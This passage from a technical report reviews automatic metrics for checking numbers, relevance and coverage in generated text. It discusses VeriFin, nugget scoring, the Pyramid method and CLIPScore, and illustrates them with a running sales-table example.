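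SP-Acc, an early metric of this kind, did poorly in a comparison by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Investigating Table-to-Text Generation Capabilities of LLMs in Real-World Information Seeking Scenarios*. They collected statements that language models had written about Wikipedia tables and asked people whether each was true of its table. The next table shows how well six metrics classified statements in TabFact, a collection of true and false statements about tables, and how well their average scores for each system correlated with the human judgements.

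| Metric | Method | Accuracy on TabFact | System-level Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Acc | Runs a query | 63.5% | 0.46 |
| NLI-Acc | Trained verifier | 65.1% | 0.53 |
| TAPAS-Acc | Trained verifier | 81.0% | 0.71 |
| TAPEX-Acc | Trained verifier | 84.2% | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | LLM judge | 78.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 80.9% | 0.82 |

The correlations cover only eight systems, so the order of the top three metrics means little. SP-Acc's weakness is clearer from its scores for individual systems. It gave GPT-4 43.2% and GPT2-C2F, an older model, 43.6%, although people judged 90% of GPT-4's statements true and only 54% of GPT2-C2F's. The fault must lie mainly in the translation of sentences into queries, because a query runs exactly as written even when it has little to do with the sentence.

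Language models have since become much better at writing code. The number check in *T2R-bench*, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on this. It has four steps:

1. A program splits the report into sentences and picks out groups of sentences that contain digits.
2. A language model turns each group into a question whose answer should be the numbers in it.
3. Three code-writing models each write a Python program that answers the question from the table.
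4. If at least two programs give the same result, the metric compares it with the report. Otherwise it discards the question.

This would catch two of the three errors in the sales report. The programs would return 570 for the total and 210 for the South, and neither matches the report. But the instructions for step 2 call for questions only about the numerical parts of a sentence. The sentence about the North would probably become "What were sales in the North in 2024 and 2025?" The answers, 120 and 150, match the report, so the metric would pass the sentence even though its main point is false. It would skip "Sales rose in most regions" because that sentence has no digits.

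The fourth step filters out faulty code, but it probably also discards the hardest calculations, where the report is most likely to be wrong. Two programs can also give the same wrong answer if both models misread an ambiguous question in the same way.

One of the generated reports that Zhang and colleagues print shows why recalculation is useful. It lists three deliveries that a warehouse worker handled, of 16, 62 and 23 pieces, and gives their average as 30.33 instead of 33.67. A verifier that looks for similar wording would miss the error, and a reader would have to calculate the average to notice it.

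The best model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, scored 53.5% on this check. It scored 74.6% for reports on single tables and 28.4% for tables with more than 50,000 cells. Some of the drop occurred because Zhang and colleagues cut off tables that were too long for the model. They found a Pearson correlation of 0.908 between their metrics and human ratings, but this figure combines number accuracy with coverage and general quality, so it doesn't show how often the number check itself is right.

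### What automatic checks missed in basketball stories

The 2021 competition shows how many errors such checks find, because Thomson and Reiter already had a careful human list of errors to compare the entries with. Four teams had to find the 622 errors in 30 new stories and give the exact position and type of each.

| Entry | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, with a human annotator | 0.84 | 0.88 |
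| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Laval University, automatic part only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Eurecom | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The best automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, first used a rule-based program to write true sentences about the game from the data. For each sentence in a story, the system then found the most similar true sentences, and a language model compared them with the story's sentence to find errors. For the sales table, the rules might produce "The East had the largest rise" and "Total sales in 2025 were €570,000". The language model could then check a claim by comparing sentences, without doing any arithmetic. However, someone has to think of every useful kind of fact in advance.

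Eurecom's entry extracted claims, identified the player and statistic each one referred to, and queried the game data. It mainly targeted wrong numbers but found only 21% of them, compared with 78% for the winning automatic entry.

In Laval's hybrid entry, programs highlighted possible errors and one person then annotated the story, guided by the highlights. This was much quicker than the full protocol with three workers. The highlights alone had a precision of only 0.33, so the person must have rejected many of them and found many errors the programs missed.

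No automatic entry found 84 of the 622 errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted these by the kind of sentence they were in:

| Kind of sentence | Errors that every automatic entry missed |
|---|---|
| Simple, such as one player's statistics under another's name | 27 |
| Comparison of two teams | 26 |
| "Only other" | 14 |
| Needs data from outside the game | 11 |
| Describes a group of players | 6 |

One story had the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28", where both numbers are right but the verb is wrong. Sentences that use "only other" are even harder to check. To verify that Ben McLemore was "the only other Net to reach double figures", a program has to confirm that he played for the Nets and scored at least ten points, then find every other Net who did so and check that the story has already mentioned them all. The winning automatic entry checked each sentence separately, so it could not check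 which players the story had already mentioned.

Errors in ordinary numbers made up 33% of all errors but only 8% of those that every automatic entry missed. Together, the automatic entries found 86% of the errors, slightly more than the human-assisted entry. However, combining the automatic entries would also combine their false alarms.

These systems are five years old, and the stories came from models that made about 20 errors per story. Thomson and Reiter expected complex errors to become a larger share of the total as programs stopped making simple ones. If they were right, a metric with the same abilities as the 2021 winner would have lower recall on today's reports.

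### VeriFin: filed figures, a formula and a solver

Some sources include machine-readable labels that define each number. US companies, for example, file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels every figure with its concept, period and unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these labels to check answers to questions about company accounts.

One of their questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. They removed the total from the evidence, so a model has to calculate it from two other lines, in millions of dollars:

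$$34{,}550 + 27{,}601 = 62{,}151$$

The first figure is research and development, and the second is selling, general and administrative expenses. (The remaining lines confirm the result: gross profit of 195,201 minus operating income of 133,050 is also 62,151.)

VeriFin checks an answer in three stages. First, a language model reads the question and proposes a plan: which figures to use, for which year and with which formula. Second, the system looks up each figure in the XBRL data and looks for an authority for the formula. This can be the question itself, the sums that the filing declares, a registry of standard definitions or the text of the filing. The answer under test plays no part in choosing the formula. Third, a solver called Z3 tests whether all the conditions can hold together:

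$$(x_1 = 34{,}550) \wedge (x_2 = 27{,}601) \wedge (\hat v = x_1 + x_2) \wedge (|\hat v - v_c| \le \tau)$$

Here $v_c$ is the answer under test, and τ is half a unit in the last digit the filing reports, or 0.5 million in this case. An answer of 62,151 passes and 62,150 fails. Read strictly, the rule would also reject "$62.2 billion", which most readers would accept.

A calculator could do the same sum, but the solver can also identify which conditions conflict. A developer can then tell whether the answer is too high or too low and trace the figures behind the verdict. VeriFin abstains if it can't find a figure or an authoritative source for the formula.

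Hall and colleagues tested it on 600 questions that they had built from company filings. The table compares it with an LLM judge on answers from two models. (The judge's count of correct answers rejected follows from its published accuracy.)

| Model that answered | Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | LLM judge | 87 | 166 | 202 |
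| Qwen3 30B | VeriFin | 0 | 304 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | LLM judge | 1 | 554 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | VeriFin | 0 | 560 | 37 |

Reducing false accepts from 87 to zero is impressive, but the judge was a weak baseline. It accepted 45% of Qwen's correct answers and 38% of its wrong ones, which is not much better than guessing. The judge seems to have been the model that gave the answers, which would explain why the judge did so much better with GPT-5.5.

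GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 questions wrong. VeriFin rejected all three, along with 37 correct answers, so more than nine in ten of its alarms were false. Someone who has to approve a figure before publication may accept that many false alarms. But VeriFin's rejection rate of 6.7% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.5 makes mistakes, because the true error rate is 0.5%.

The false rejections came mostly from the first two stages. In one case, VeriFin checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. In another, it treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value and subtracted depreciation a second time. The solver then made a precise calculation for the wrong problem, much as SP-Acc did.

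The 600 questions also suit VeriFin especially well, because Hall and colleagues built them from the sums declared in filings, which are also the source of VeriFin's formulas. VeriFin reached a verdict on nearly all of them. On two older collections, it abstained on 30% and 20% of the questions that GPT-5.5 answered, respectively. It still accepted no wrong answers there, while the judge accepted 9 and 31. However, 19 of the 59 definitions in VeriFin's registry were specific to one of these collections, and the researchers chose questions from the other only if a matching filing existed. Some of the perfect scores are also based on very few answers. For example, with the weakest models, VeriFin accepted only ten answers on the smaller collection, which is compatible with a true precision as low as 69%.

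An ordinary sales table has no such labels, so someone would have to specify which column contains sales, what the units are and how the company calculates growth. That is realistic for a monthly report with a fixed layout, but much less so for a program that must handle any table a user uploads.

### Changing numbers to see whether a verifier notices

Many figures come from prose, and checking those takes a language model. Researchers can test the model by altering the numbers in true claims, as *FinNuE* did for BERTScore. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) used claims from fact-checking websites, each with written evidence. They made six kinds of edit meant to turn a true claim into a false one, then asked models whether the edited claim was true or false.

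The table shows how often GPT-5.4 Pro and a small model, Qwen3 8B, gave the intended answer, "false". The small model had extra training on edited claims.

| Edit | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3 8B with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number in words | 3.5% → thirty-five percent | 86% | 99% |
| Wrong approximation | 50 years → about 5 years | 93% | 98% |
| Wrong range | 30 million → 10–15 million | 93% | 98% |
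| Random number | 12 points → 47 points | 90% | 99% |
| Minus sign | 5% → −5% | 39% | 100% |
| Masked number | 3.5% → #### | 17% | 100% |
| All edits | | 74.0% | 98.7% |

GPT-5.4 Pro got about 90% right on the first four kinds of edit. Masked numbers and minus signs made up a quarter of the edited claims but accounted for roughly three quarters of its errors. The gap between 74.0% and 98.7% therefore depends mostly on whether "false" is the right answer for those two kinds of edit.

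A claim with a masked number, such as "Unemployment fell to #### in February 2020", probably isn't false, because it gives no figure for the evidence to contradict. Aarnes and Setty label it false because it omits the number, but a careful person would call it incomplete or impossible to check, and the models weren't allowed to give that answer. Their results suggest that the label is a convention that a model has to learn. When they trained Qwen3 8B on every kind of edit except masking, it was right about only 13% of masked claims but did well on all the other kinds. A masked number in a report is still a fault, but a one-line search for "####" would find it.

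The minus signs are a fairer test, because earnings of −5% are very different from earnings of 5%. But there were only 52 such claims, and the edits can look like accidental errors. In an earlier study, *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) read the reasoning that two models wrote before answering. The models often dismissed the minus sign as a typo or a stray hyphen. They treated masked numbers as blanks and filled them in from the evidence.

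Adding examples of edited claims to the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, from 59% to 88% on minus signs, and Qwen3 32B from 16% to 68% on masked numbers. But the examples also made the models stricter. Gemini's acceptance rate for unedited true claims fell from 72% to 63%. One claim gave $330,000 where the evidence had $300,000. A model classed this as a minor discrepancy and accepted the claim without the examples, but rejected it with them. Anyone who uses a language model to check figures should therefore state the tolerance in the prompt rather than leave it to the model.

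A tendency to answer "false" also raises scores on edited claims. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of the true, unedited claims, so this tendency may explain some of its success on the edited ones. The trained Qwen3 8B rejected only 5%, which is better evidence that its answers depend on the numbers.

Training a verifier only on unedited claims can make it worse at detecting edits. After such training, Qwen3 8B accepted 96% of the true claims but detected fewer than 9% of the edits. It had evidently learned to recognise claims that sounded like their evidence. Adding edited claims to the training data fixed this, and even a model with 0.6 billion parameters then detected 88% of the edits.

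The fix did not carry over to a slightly different task. In VitaminC, a collection based on Wikipedia revisions, the claim stays the same and a number in the evidence changes. Training on the edited claims lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on this collection from 91% to 78%. For example, the trained model treated "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". It had learned to check whether two numbers were close, which works for copying and rounding but not for comparisons. A model trained on both collections scored 98% on each.

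A score of 98.7% therefore shows that a model can handle the kinds of edit it was trained on. All these tests also supplied the right evidence and needed at most a simple comparison. Aarnes and Setty caution that their results may not extend to unit conversions, date arithmetic or numbers in tables. To find out whether a verifier can check growth rates, a developer should test it on claims whose growth rates have been altered.

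### A right answer from the wrong method

A figure can be right even though the method behind it is wrong. Total sales rose from 560 to 570, so the correct growth rate is 10/560, or 1.8%. Dividing by the wrong year's total gives 10/570, which also rounds to 1.8%. A program that recalculates the figure would approve both, but the second method would turn the West's 44% fall into a 78% fall. It therefore makes sense to score the answer and the reasoning separately when a text shows its working.

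For *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026), several people marked each model's answers to 50 statistics questions on topics such as probability, regression and hypothesis tests. They gave separate scores from 0 to 5 for the final answer, the step-by-step explanation, and the interpretation and reasoning.

| Model | Final answer | Explanation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
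| Llama 3 8B | 2.51 | 3.56 | 3.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on statistics | 3.40 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.89 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo, trained on statistics | 4.19 | 4.37 | 4.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 4.26 | 4.53 | 4.62 |

Every model scored lower for its final answers than for its explanations. Training improved Llama's answers by 0.89 points but its explanations by only 0.09, so the two scores measure different things. Either the models often chose a sensible method and then made arithmetic mistakes, or the markers were generous to explanations that read well. The markers agreed with each other more on the final answers than on the other two scores.

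The overall mark gives 40% weight to the final answer, 35% to the explanation and 25% to the reasoning. A wrong answer with a perfect explanation and perfect reasoning would therefore get 3 out of 5, while a correct answer with no working would get 2. That ranking may suit a statistics exam, but it would be wrong for a sales report.

Nagarkar and colleagues then compared several metrics with the human scores. Kendall's coefficient was at most 0.11 for each of BLEU, BERTScore, a similar embedding metric and perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For BERTScore, it was 0.05 for final answers and 0.00 for reasoning.

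They conclude that LLM judges are far better. The advantage is modest when measured by average distance from the human mark, which was 0.89 points for DeepSeek as a judge and 1.07 for BERTScore. But this measure overstates how good BERTScore is, because a metric that gave every answer the same middling score could stay fairly close to the human marks without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The three judges were also among the models being tested, so they may have favoured their own answers.

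A report can contain reasoning errors even when every number in it is right. The warehouse report in *T2R-bench* concludes that one worker is more efficient than another because his deliveries were larger, and it recommends extra training for the other. It has no data on how long the deliveries took and assumes they all took the same time. A program could correct all the report's averages and still leave this conclusion unchanged.

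## Measuring relevance: whether the text says what matters

Every figure in a sales report can be correct while the report omits a fall in sales in the West, which is what a manager most needs to know. A relevance metric should detect that omission. But researchers use "relevance" for several quantities, and a metric that measures one well can be useless for another.

### What raters mean by relevance

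In summarisation, relevance usually means the choice of important content. *SummEval*'s raters scored it from 1 to 5 and were told to lower the score for repetition and unnecessary material, so one number combines coverage with the absence of padding. In *HighRES* (2019), a method for rating summaries, judges give separate scores from 1 to 100 for whether a summary contains all the important information and whether it contains only important information.

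In question answering, relevance means how well the content fits the question. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) rates individual facts on a five-point scale. A fact scores 5 if any valid answer must include it, 3 if a long answer could include it, and 1 if it has nothing to do with the question. When someone asks for the range of an Airbus A380, the range scores 5 and the fact that the aircraft has four engines scores 2.

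The sentence "The East grew most, from €80,000 to €120,000" fully answers the question of which region grew most, without padding, but it is a poor summary of the sales table because it leaves out the total and the West.

Correlations with differently defined ratings are therefore not comparable. Suppose people rate three reports separately for coverage and for the absence of padding:

| Report | All important points present | Only important points present |
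|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Long | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A metric that measured coverage perfectly would have a correlation of +1 with the first set of ratings and −1 with the second. Its correlation with a combined rating would depend on how heavily the raters penalised padding.

SummEval's results suggest that the penalty for repetition strongly affects relevance ratings. Across its 16 systems, chrF had the highest Kendall correlation with relevance, at 0.59, compared with 0.41 for ROUGE-1 and 0.24 for ROUGE-L. A count of repeated two-word sequences had a correlation of −0.46, stronger than that of any metric except chrF. That count ignores the source, so it would probably correlate much more weakly with ratings of coverage alone.

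People also disagree about relevance. SummEval's three experts still differed most on relevance and coherence after a second round in which they reviewed their largest disagreements. Crowd workers' ratings of the same summaries had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. Even so, a prompt for an LLM judge in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still repeats the definition word for word.

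Some of the disagreement comes from not knowing who the summary is for. *Automatic summarising* (1998) argues that nobody can evaluate a summary properly without knowing its purpose. When Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) evaluated report-writing systems in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, they gave each system a description of the reader along with the request, and they paired 11 of their 50 topics with two different readers.

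### The Pyramid method

In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed deciding what is important by having several writers summarise the same source. An annotator looks for content that recurs across the summaries, whatever its wording, and divides it into units no longer than a clause. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four mentioned that two Libyans were accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that unit has a weight of 3. The approach is called the pyramid method because ranking the units by weight puts a few at the top and many at the bottom.

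Suppose four analysts summarise the sales table and produce these units:

| Content unit | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sales in the West fell to €90,000 | 4 |
| The East grew most | 3 |
| Total sales were almost flat, at €570,000 | 3 |
| Sales in the North rose to €150,000 | 2 |
| Sales in the South rose slightly | 1 |
| The West is now the smallest region | 1 |

The Pyramid score divides the total weight of the units in a text by the highest total possible for the same number of units:

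$$P = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,D_i}{\text{Max}} \qquad \text{Max} = \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} i\,|T_i| + j\Big(X - \sum_{i=j+1}^{n}|T_i|\Big)$$

Here n is the number of reference writers, $D_i$ is the number of units of weight i in the text, and $T_i$ is the set of all units with that weight. X is the total number of units in the text, including units that no reference writer used, which have weight zero. An ideal text contains the X heaviest units, and j is the lowest weight among them.

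A text that mentions the East, the North and the South has a weight of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The three highest-weighted units add up to 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so the text scores 0.6. The analyst's version from the start of this report mentions the total, the East and the West, and scores 1.0.

The formula can give full marks to a text that omits important content. A text that mentions only the fall in the West scores 4/4, because the ideal text it is compared with also has only one unit. This hardly mattered for Nenkova and Passonneau's summaries, which were all about 100 words long. For texts of different lengths, a developer can fix X in the denominator at the number of units in a typical reference. With X fixed at 3, the one-unit text scores 0.4.

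### Why one reference is not enough

Suppose the only reference is the analyst's version, and a program writes that sales in the West fell to €90,000, that the West is now the smallest region and that sales in the North rose to €150,000. Only one of the reference's three units appears in the program's text, so the text's coverage is 0.33. The same text scores (4 + 1 + 2)/10, or 0.7, against the full pyramid. With the single reference, the program gets no credit for two points that other analysts considered worth making.

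This is a problem whenever several selections are equally good, which Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown consider normal for summaries in *The Pyramid Method*. If a pyramid has two units in its top tier and four in the next, there are six ideal summaries of four units.

Nenkova and Passonneau measured how much scores depend on the choice of reference summaries, using ten human summaries of each of three news topics. With a single reference, changing which summary they used could move a score by as much as 0.5. Scoring with one reference also put 8% of pairs of clearly different summaries in the wrong order, while pyramids built from four references misordered none. The average rank correlation with a pyramid built from nine references was 0.41 for one reference and 0.87 for four. They recommend using four or five references.

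Counting shared words did not solve the problem, even with more references. The average rank correlation between word-overlap scores and nine-reference pyramid scores was 0.12 with one reference and never rose above 0.35 with more. Each comparison involved only five summaries, but the gap is large.

A reference can also be a bad example of relevance. SummEval's experts gave the original reference summaries an average of 3.77 for relevance, compared with 4.27 for the best system and 4.14 for a program that copied the first three sentences of the article. Many of the references contained links and teasers for other articles, so a program could match them fully only by adding the same clutter.

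The Pyramid method's main disadvantage is that it takes a lot of work. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) found that content units were most useful for ranking short summaries and less useful for ranking longer summaries or whole systems.

### Nuggets: a checklist of facts

Nugget scoring replaces the reference summaries with a checklist of facts, called nuggets, that an assessor can mark as present in an answer or absent from it. The method dates from a 2003 evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which tests search and question-answering systems using assessors provided by the US standards agency NIST. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists the nuggets, labelling each one "vital" if a good answer must include it or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. A nugget's weight therefore depends on one person's judgement rather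 than on how many writers mention it.

The main score in Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully contains:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets fully present in the answer}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

If the vital nuggets for the sales table are the total, the growth in the East and the fall in the West, the flawed report scores zero. Four of its seven claims are true, but none of those four contains a vital nugget.

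Writing a list of nuggets by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours per question. Pradeep and colleagues' system, AutoNuggetizer, uses GPT-4o instead. The model reads the relevant documents in turn and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets. It then labels each one as vital or okay, and the system keeps the top 20. Finally, the model marks each nugget as fully present, partly present or absent in an answer.

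Other systems write nuggets as questions with acceptable answers. In *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, "305 feet" and "93 meters" can both count as answers to a question about the Statue of Liberty's height. One of its methods for selecting the most important questions counts how many documents mention a fact, much as the Pyramid method counts how many writers do.

Selection is necessary because models can produce far too many nuggets. In a trial run for RAGTIME, language models wrote an average of 146 questions per report from passages that assessors had highlighted. When the assessors wrote the questions themselves, the average was 16.

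### How well nugget scores agree with assessors

The table shows how closely rankings of systems by automatic nugget scores matched rankings that involved more human work.

| Data | Automatic steps | Human steps in the comparison | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC RAG 2024 | Listing and matching | Editing a model's list, then matching | 0.89 |
| TREC RAG 2024 | Listing and matching | Listing and matching | 0.73 |
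| RAGTIME 2025 | Matching | Matching | 0.55 |
| DoGMaTiQ, on TREC data | Listing and matching | Listing | 0.73 |
| DoGMaTiQ, on TREC data | Listing and matching | Listing and matching | 0.51 |

The automatic method's 0.89 is probably too high, because the assessors started from a model's list. Part of the gap between it and the result for fully manual work comes from the number of questions. The fully manual comparison covered 20 instead of 36, and with only 20 questions the 0.89 fell to 0.83. DoGMaTiQ's 0.73 is also too high, because the same program matched nuggets to reports on both sides of that comparison, so its mistakes affected both rankings. When people also did the matching, the coefficient fell to 0.51.

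The RAGTIME figure comes from an old model, Llama 3 70B, and the human judgements used as the standard were incomplete. A fault in distributing the work left about a third of the citation judgements undone, so GPT-5 Mini made them instead. These judgements affect coverage because a nugget counts only if the cited documents support the sentence that contains it.

As with summarisation metrics, agreement can be much lower among systems of similar quality. Li and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 75 systems in which the coefficient was 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the top 20. DoGMaTiQ's agreement hardly changed when they compared only a subset of high-priority systems.

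Agreement was much lower for single questions. In the 2024 data, the average coefficient within a question was between 0.36 and 0.54 when everything was automatic. With lists that people had edited, automating only the matching raised it from 0.49 to 0.66. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again found the best agreement on vital nuggets when a model did only the matching. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) also favours having people choose the facts and a model look for them. This makes sense because it leaves people the subjective work of deciding what matters and spares them the tedious matching.

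The scores are less trustworthy than the rankings. In 2024, assessors marked 35.6% of the nuggets on the edited lists as fully present in the answers, while GPT-4o marked 27.2%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave higher scores than the assessors did. For the 20 systems that assessors marked by hand, the average score for vital nuggets was 0.25 with human matching and 0.34 with automatic matching, although both used the same lists. The gap was larger in RAGTIME, where the system with the best combined score had a coverage of 0.23 according to people and 0.50 according to the automatic method, so an automatic score of 0.50 doesn't show that a report contains half of what it should.

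Nugget scores don't penalise padding either. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) found that scores generally rose with answer length. TREC reduced this effect by limiting answers to 400 words, but a developer who uses the method without a limit will favour long texts.

### Three ways to find what is missing

Dejl and colleagues' metrics don't need a checklist. They compare an answer with a set of background texts and list the relevant facts that it covers, $A_{\text{in}}$, and those it omits, $A_{\text{out}}$. The score is the share covered:

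$$S = \frac{|A_{\text{in}}|}{|A_{\text{in}}| + |A_{\text{out}}|}$$

They tried three ways to make the lists, which would find the missing West in different ways:

- The entailment method splits the answer and the background texts into single statements, discards irrelevant ones and tests which statements imply which. "Sales in the West fell" would count as missing because nothing in the report implies it.
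- The question-answering method writes questions and answers them from both sides. "What happened to sales in the West?" would have an answer in the background texts but none in the report.
- The end-to-end method gives a language model everything at once and tells it to list the covered and missing facts.

The entailment method takes a lot of computation. With 10 statements in the answer and 50 in the background texts, it needs 2 × 10 × 50 + 50 × 49 = 3,450 comparisons.

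The researchers tested the metrics on pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages, with answers that drew on neither, one or both. In one example, an answer says that Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022 but omits the passage that says it doesn't. A person checked each method's lists for 50 answers without knowing which method had produced each list.

| Method | Lists with no errors | Most common faults |
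|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 48% | Covered facts marked as missing, or the reverse |
| Question answering | 66% | Relevant facts missed, duplicates |
| End to end | 88% | A few wrong markings and missed facts |

The entailment method judges each pair of statements without context, which probably explains its errors. The question-answering method misses any fact that its questions don't cover. The simplest method did best here, but on a second collection, with longer texts, it sometimes missed facts that were worded differently. Its results also varied more with the choice of language model.

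Most of the testing relied on an automatic check, because the data had no complete lists of missing facts. An output passed if its score was 0 for an answer that used neither passage, 1 for an answer that used both, or between 0 and 1 for an answer that used one. The check agreed with human judgements of whether the lists were correct in 81.3% of cases. People judged about two thirds of the outputs correct, so if the check passed a similar share, the two would agree 56% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.57. The check is also lenient, since scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both pass for an answer that used one passage.

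These tests show that the metrics can detect a missing side of a dispute. They didn't cover the harder case of a long report with one important omission among many trivial ones. The scores also depend on the method. For one model's answers to 500 Reddit questions, the average was 0.71 with question answering and 0.83 with the end-to-end method, probably because the question-answering method covered more small facts.

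### Accuracy against coverage

Like FActScore, any score based only on accuracy rewards a writer for saying little. Suppose S of a text's n claims are true and the writer adds one more, which has a probability p of being true. The expected score rises only if

$$\frac{S + p}{n + 1} > \frac{S}{n} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{S}{n}$$

Adding a claim that is 90% likely to be right therefore lowers the expected score of a 95% accurate text, even if that claim is the most important one.

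Here are three drafts of the sales report:

- Draft 1: The East grew most.
- Draft 2: The East grew most. Sales in the West fell to €90,000. Total sales were €590,000.
- Draft 3: The East grew most. Sales in the West fell to €90,000. Total sales were almost flat, at €570,000. Sales in the North rose by 30%. Sales in the South reached €220,000.

Each sentence counts as one claim, and coverage is the share of the three vital nuggets that a draft states correctly. The recall in F1@K instead counts any true claim. The total in draft 2 is wrong, as are the last two sentences of draft 3 (the North grew by 25%, and the South reached €210,000).

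| Draft | Accuracy | Coverage | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Accuracy falls from draft to draft while coverage rises. F1 gives the two equal weight and puts draft 3 first. The last column comes from a general version of F1,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where P is accuracy, R is coverage and β sets the importance of coverage. With β = 0.5, accuracy matters more and the order reverses. The choice of weight alone decides which draft is best.

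Real systems face the same trade-off. RAGTIME measured nugget coverage and the share of a report's sentences that their citations supported, and Lawrie and colleagues found no system that was best at both. In the human assessments, the run with the highest coverage (0.232) had only 31% of its sentences supported, while the run with the most support (64%) had a coverage of 0.178. One run scored 0.971 for support and 0.009 for coverage in the automatic evaluation, which means its citations supported nearly everything it wrote but it left out almost all the information the reader had requested.

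A combined score is convenient for a leaderboard and stops a system from winning with one safe sentence. But a developer needs the two figures separately, because a program that makes false statements needs better checking, while one that leaves things out needs better content selection. Where errors have serious consequences, it makes more sense to set a minimum accuracy first and compare coverage only among the texts that reach it. With a minimum of 0.95, only draft 1 would qualify, and the manager would still not learn about the West. An F1 of 0.75 does not show that none of the three drafts is fit to send.

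## Scoring descriptions of charts, images and video

A metric that checks text against a table has exact figures to work from, which is why VeriFin can be so strict. When the source is a picture, the metric first has to read it, and a misreading affects every check that follows.

Suppose the sales table exists only as a bar chart with no figures printed on the bars. A model estimates the height of each bar, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 (in thousands of euros). To check whether the North had the largest rise, it has to compare the rise in the East with the rise in the North, which takes four readings:

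$$(120 - 80) - (150 - 120) = 10 \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{4 \times 5^2} = 10$$

The true gap is no larger than the typical error, so the model's readings would wrongly show the North growing more about 16% of the time. Checking single figures is easier but still unreliable. A tolerance of €10,000 would accept 95% of correct figures, but it would also accept the flawed report's €220,000 for the South about half the time.

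### CLIPScore: one number for the whole match

The best-known metric for image captions doesn't read figures at all. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, turns an image into one vector and a caption into another. Its training made the two vectors similar for true pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used the similarity as a score that needs no reference:

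$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\, 0)$$

where **c** is the caption's vector and **v** the image's. The cosines they observed ran from about 0 to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over most of the range from 0 to 1.

On one set of photographs, CLIPScore's Kendall correlation with expert ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.31 for BLEU, even though BLEU had four or five reference captions per image. This was probably not due to CLIP having memorised the pictures, because on 250 private photographs that had never been online, CLIPScore picked the same caption as most raters 86% of the time.

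CLIPScore also did well at telling true captions from copies with one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", scoring the true caption higher in 87% of pairs. But a metric can pass this test even if the error lowers its score only slightly, as with the perturbation tests for translation. *Models See Hallucinations* (Liu and Wan, 2023) used a harder test, in which people rated the factual accuracy of captions that five models had written for 200 photographs. CLIPScore's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.36, about the same as ROUGE-L's (0.36) and CIDEr's (0.38).

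CLIPScore is weakest when a caption contains information that the picture can't show. For news photographs, it agreed with people's choice between two captions 65% of the time, compared with 93% for METEOR, an older word-matching metric. In one case it scored "The dining room at Elle Decor" higher, while people preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, which was touring the house, a fact nobody could learn from the photograph. The comparison between the metrics favours METEOR, though, because the raters had to choose the caption closer to the one the newspaper had printed, which is almost what METEOR measures.

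Charts are a poor fit for a different reason. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels and represents it as a vector of 512 numbers. If a sales chart that size had a 200-pixel axis running from €0 to €250,000, the difference between €210,000 and €220,000 would be 8 pixels. The vector is unlikely to preserve that difference, and changing one digit in a long description probably has little effect on the description's vector.

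### Video frames and detected objects

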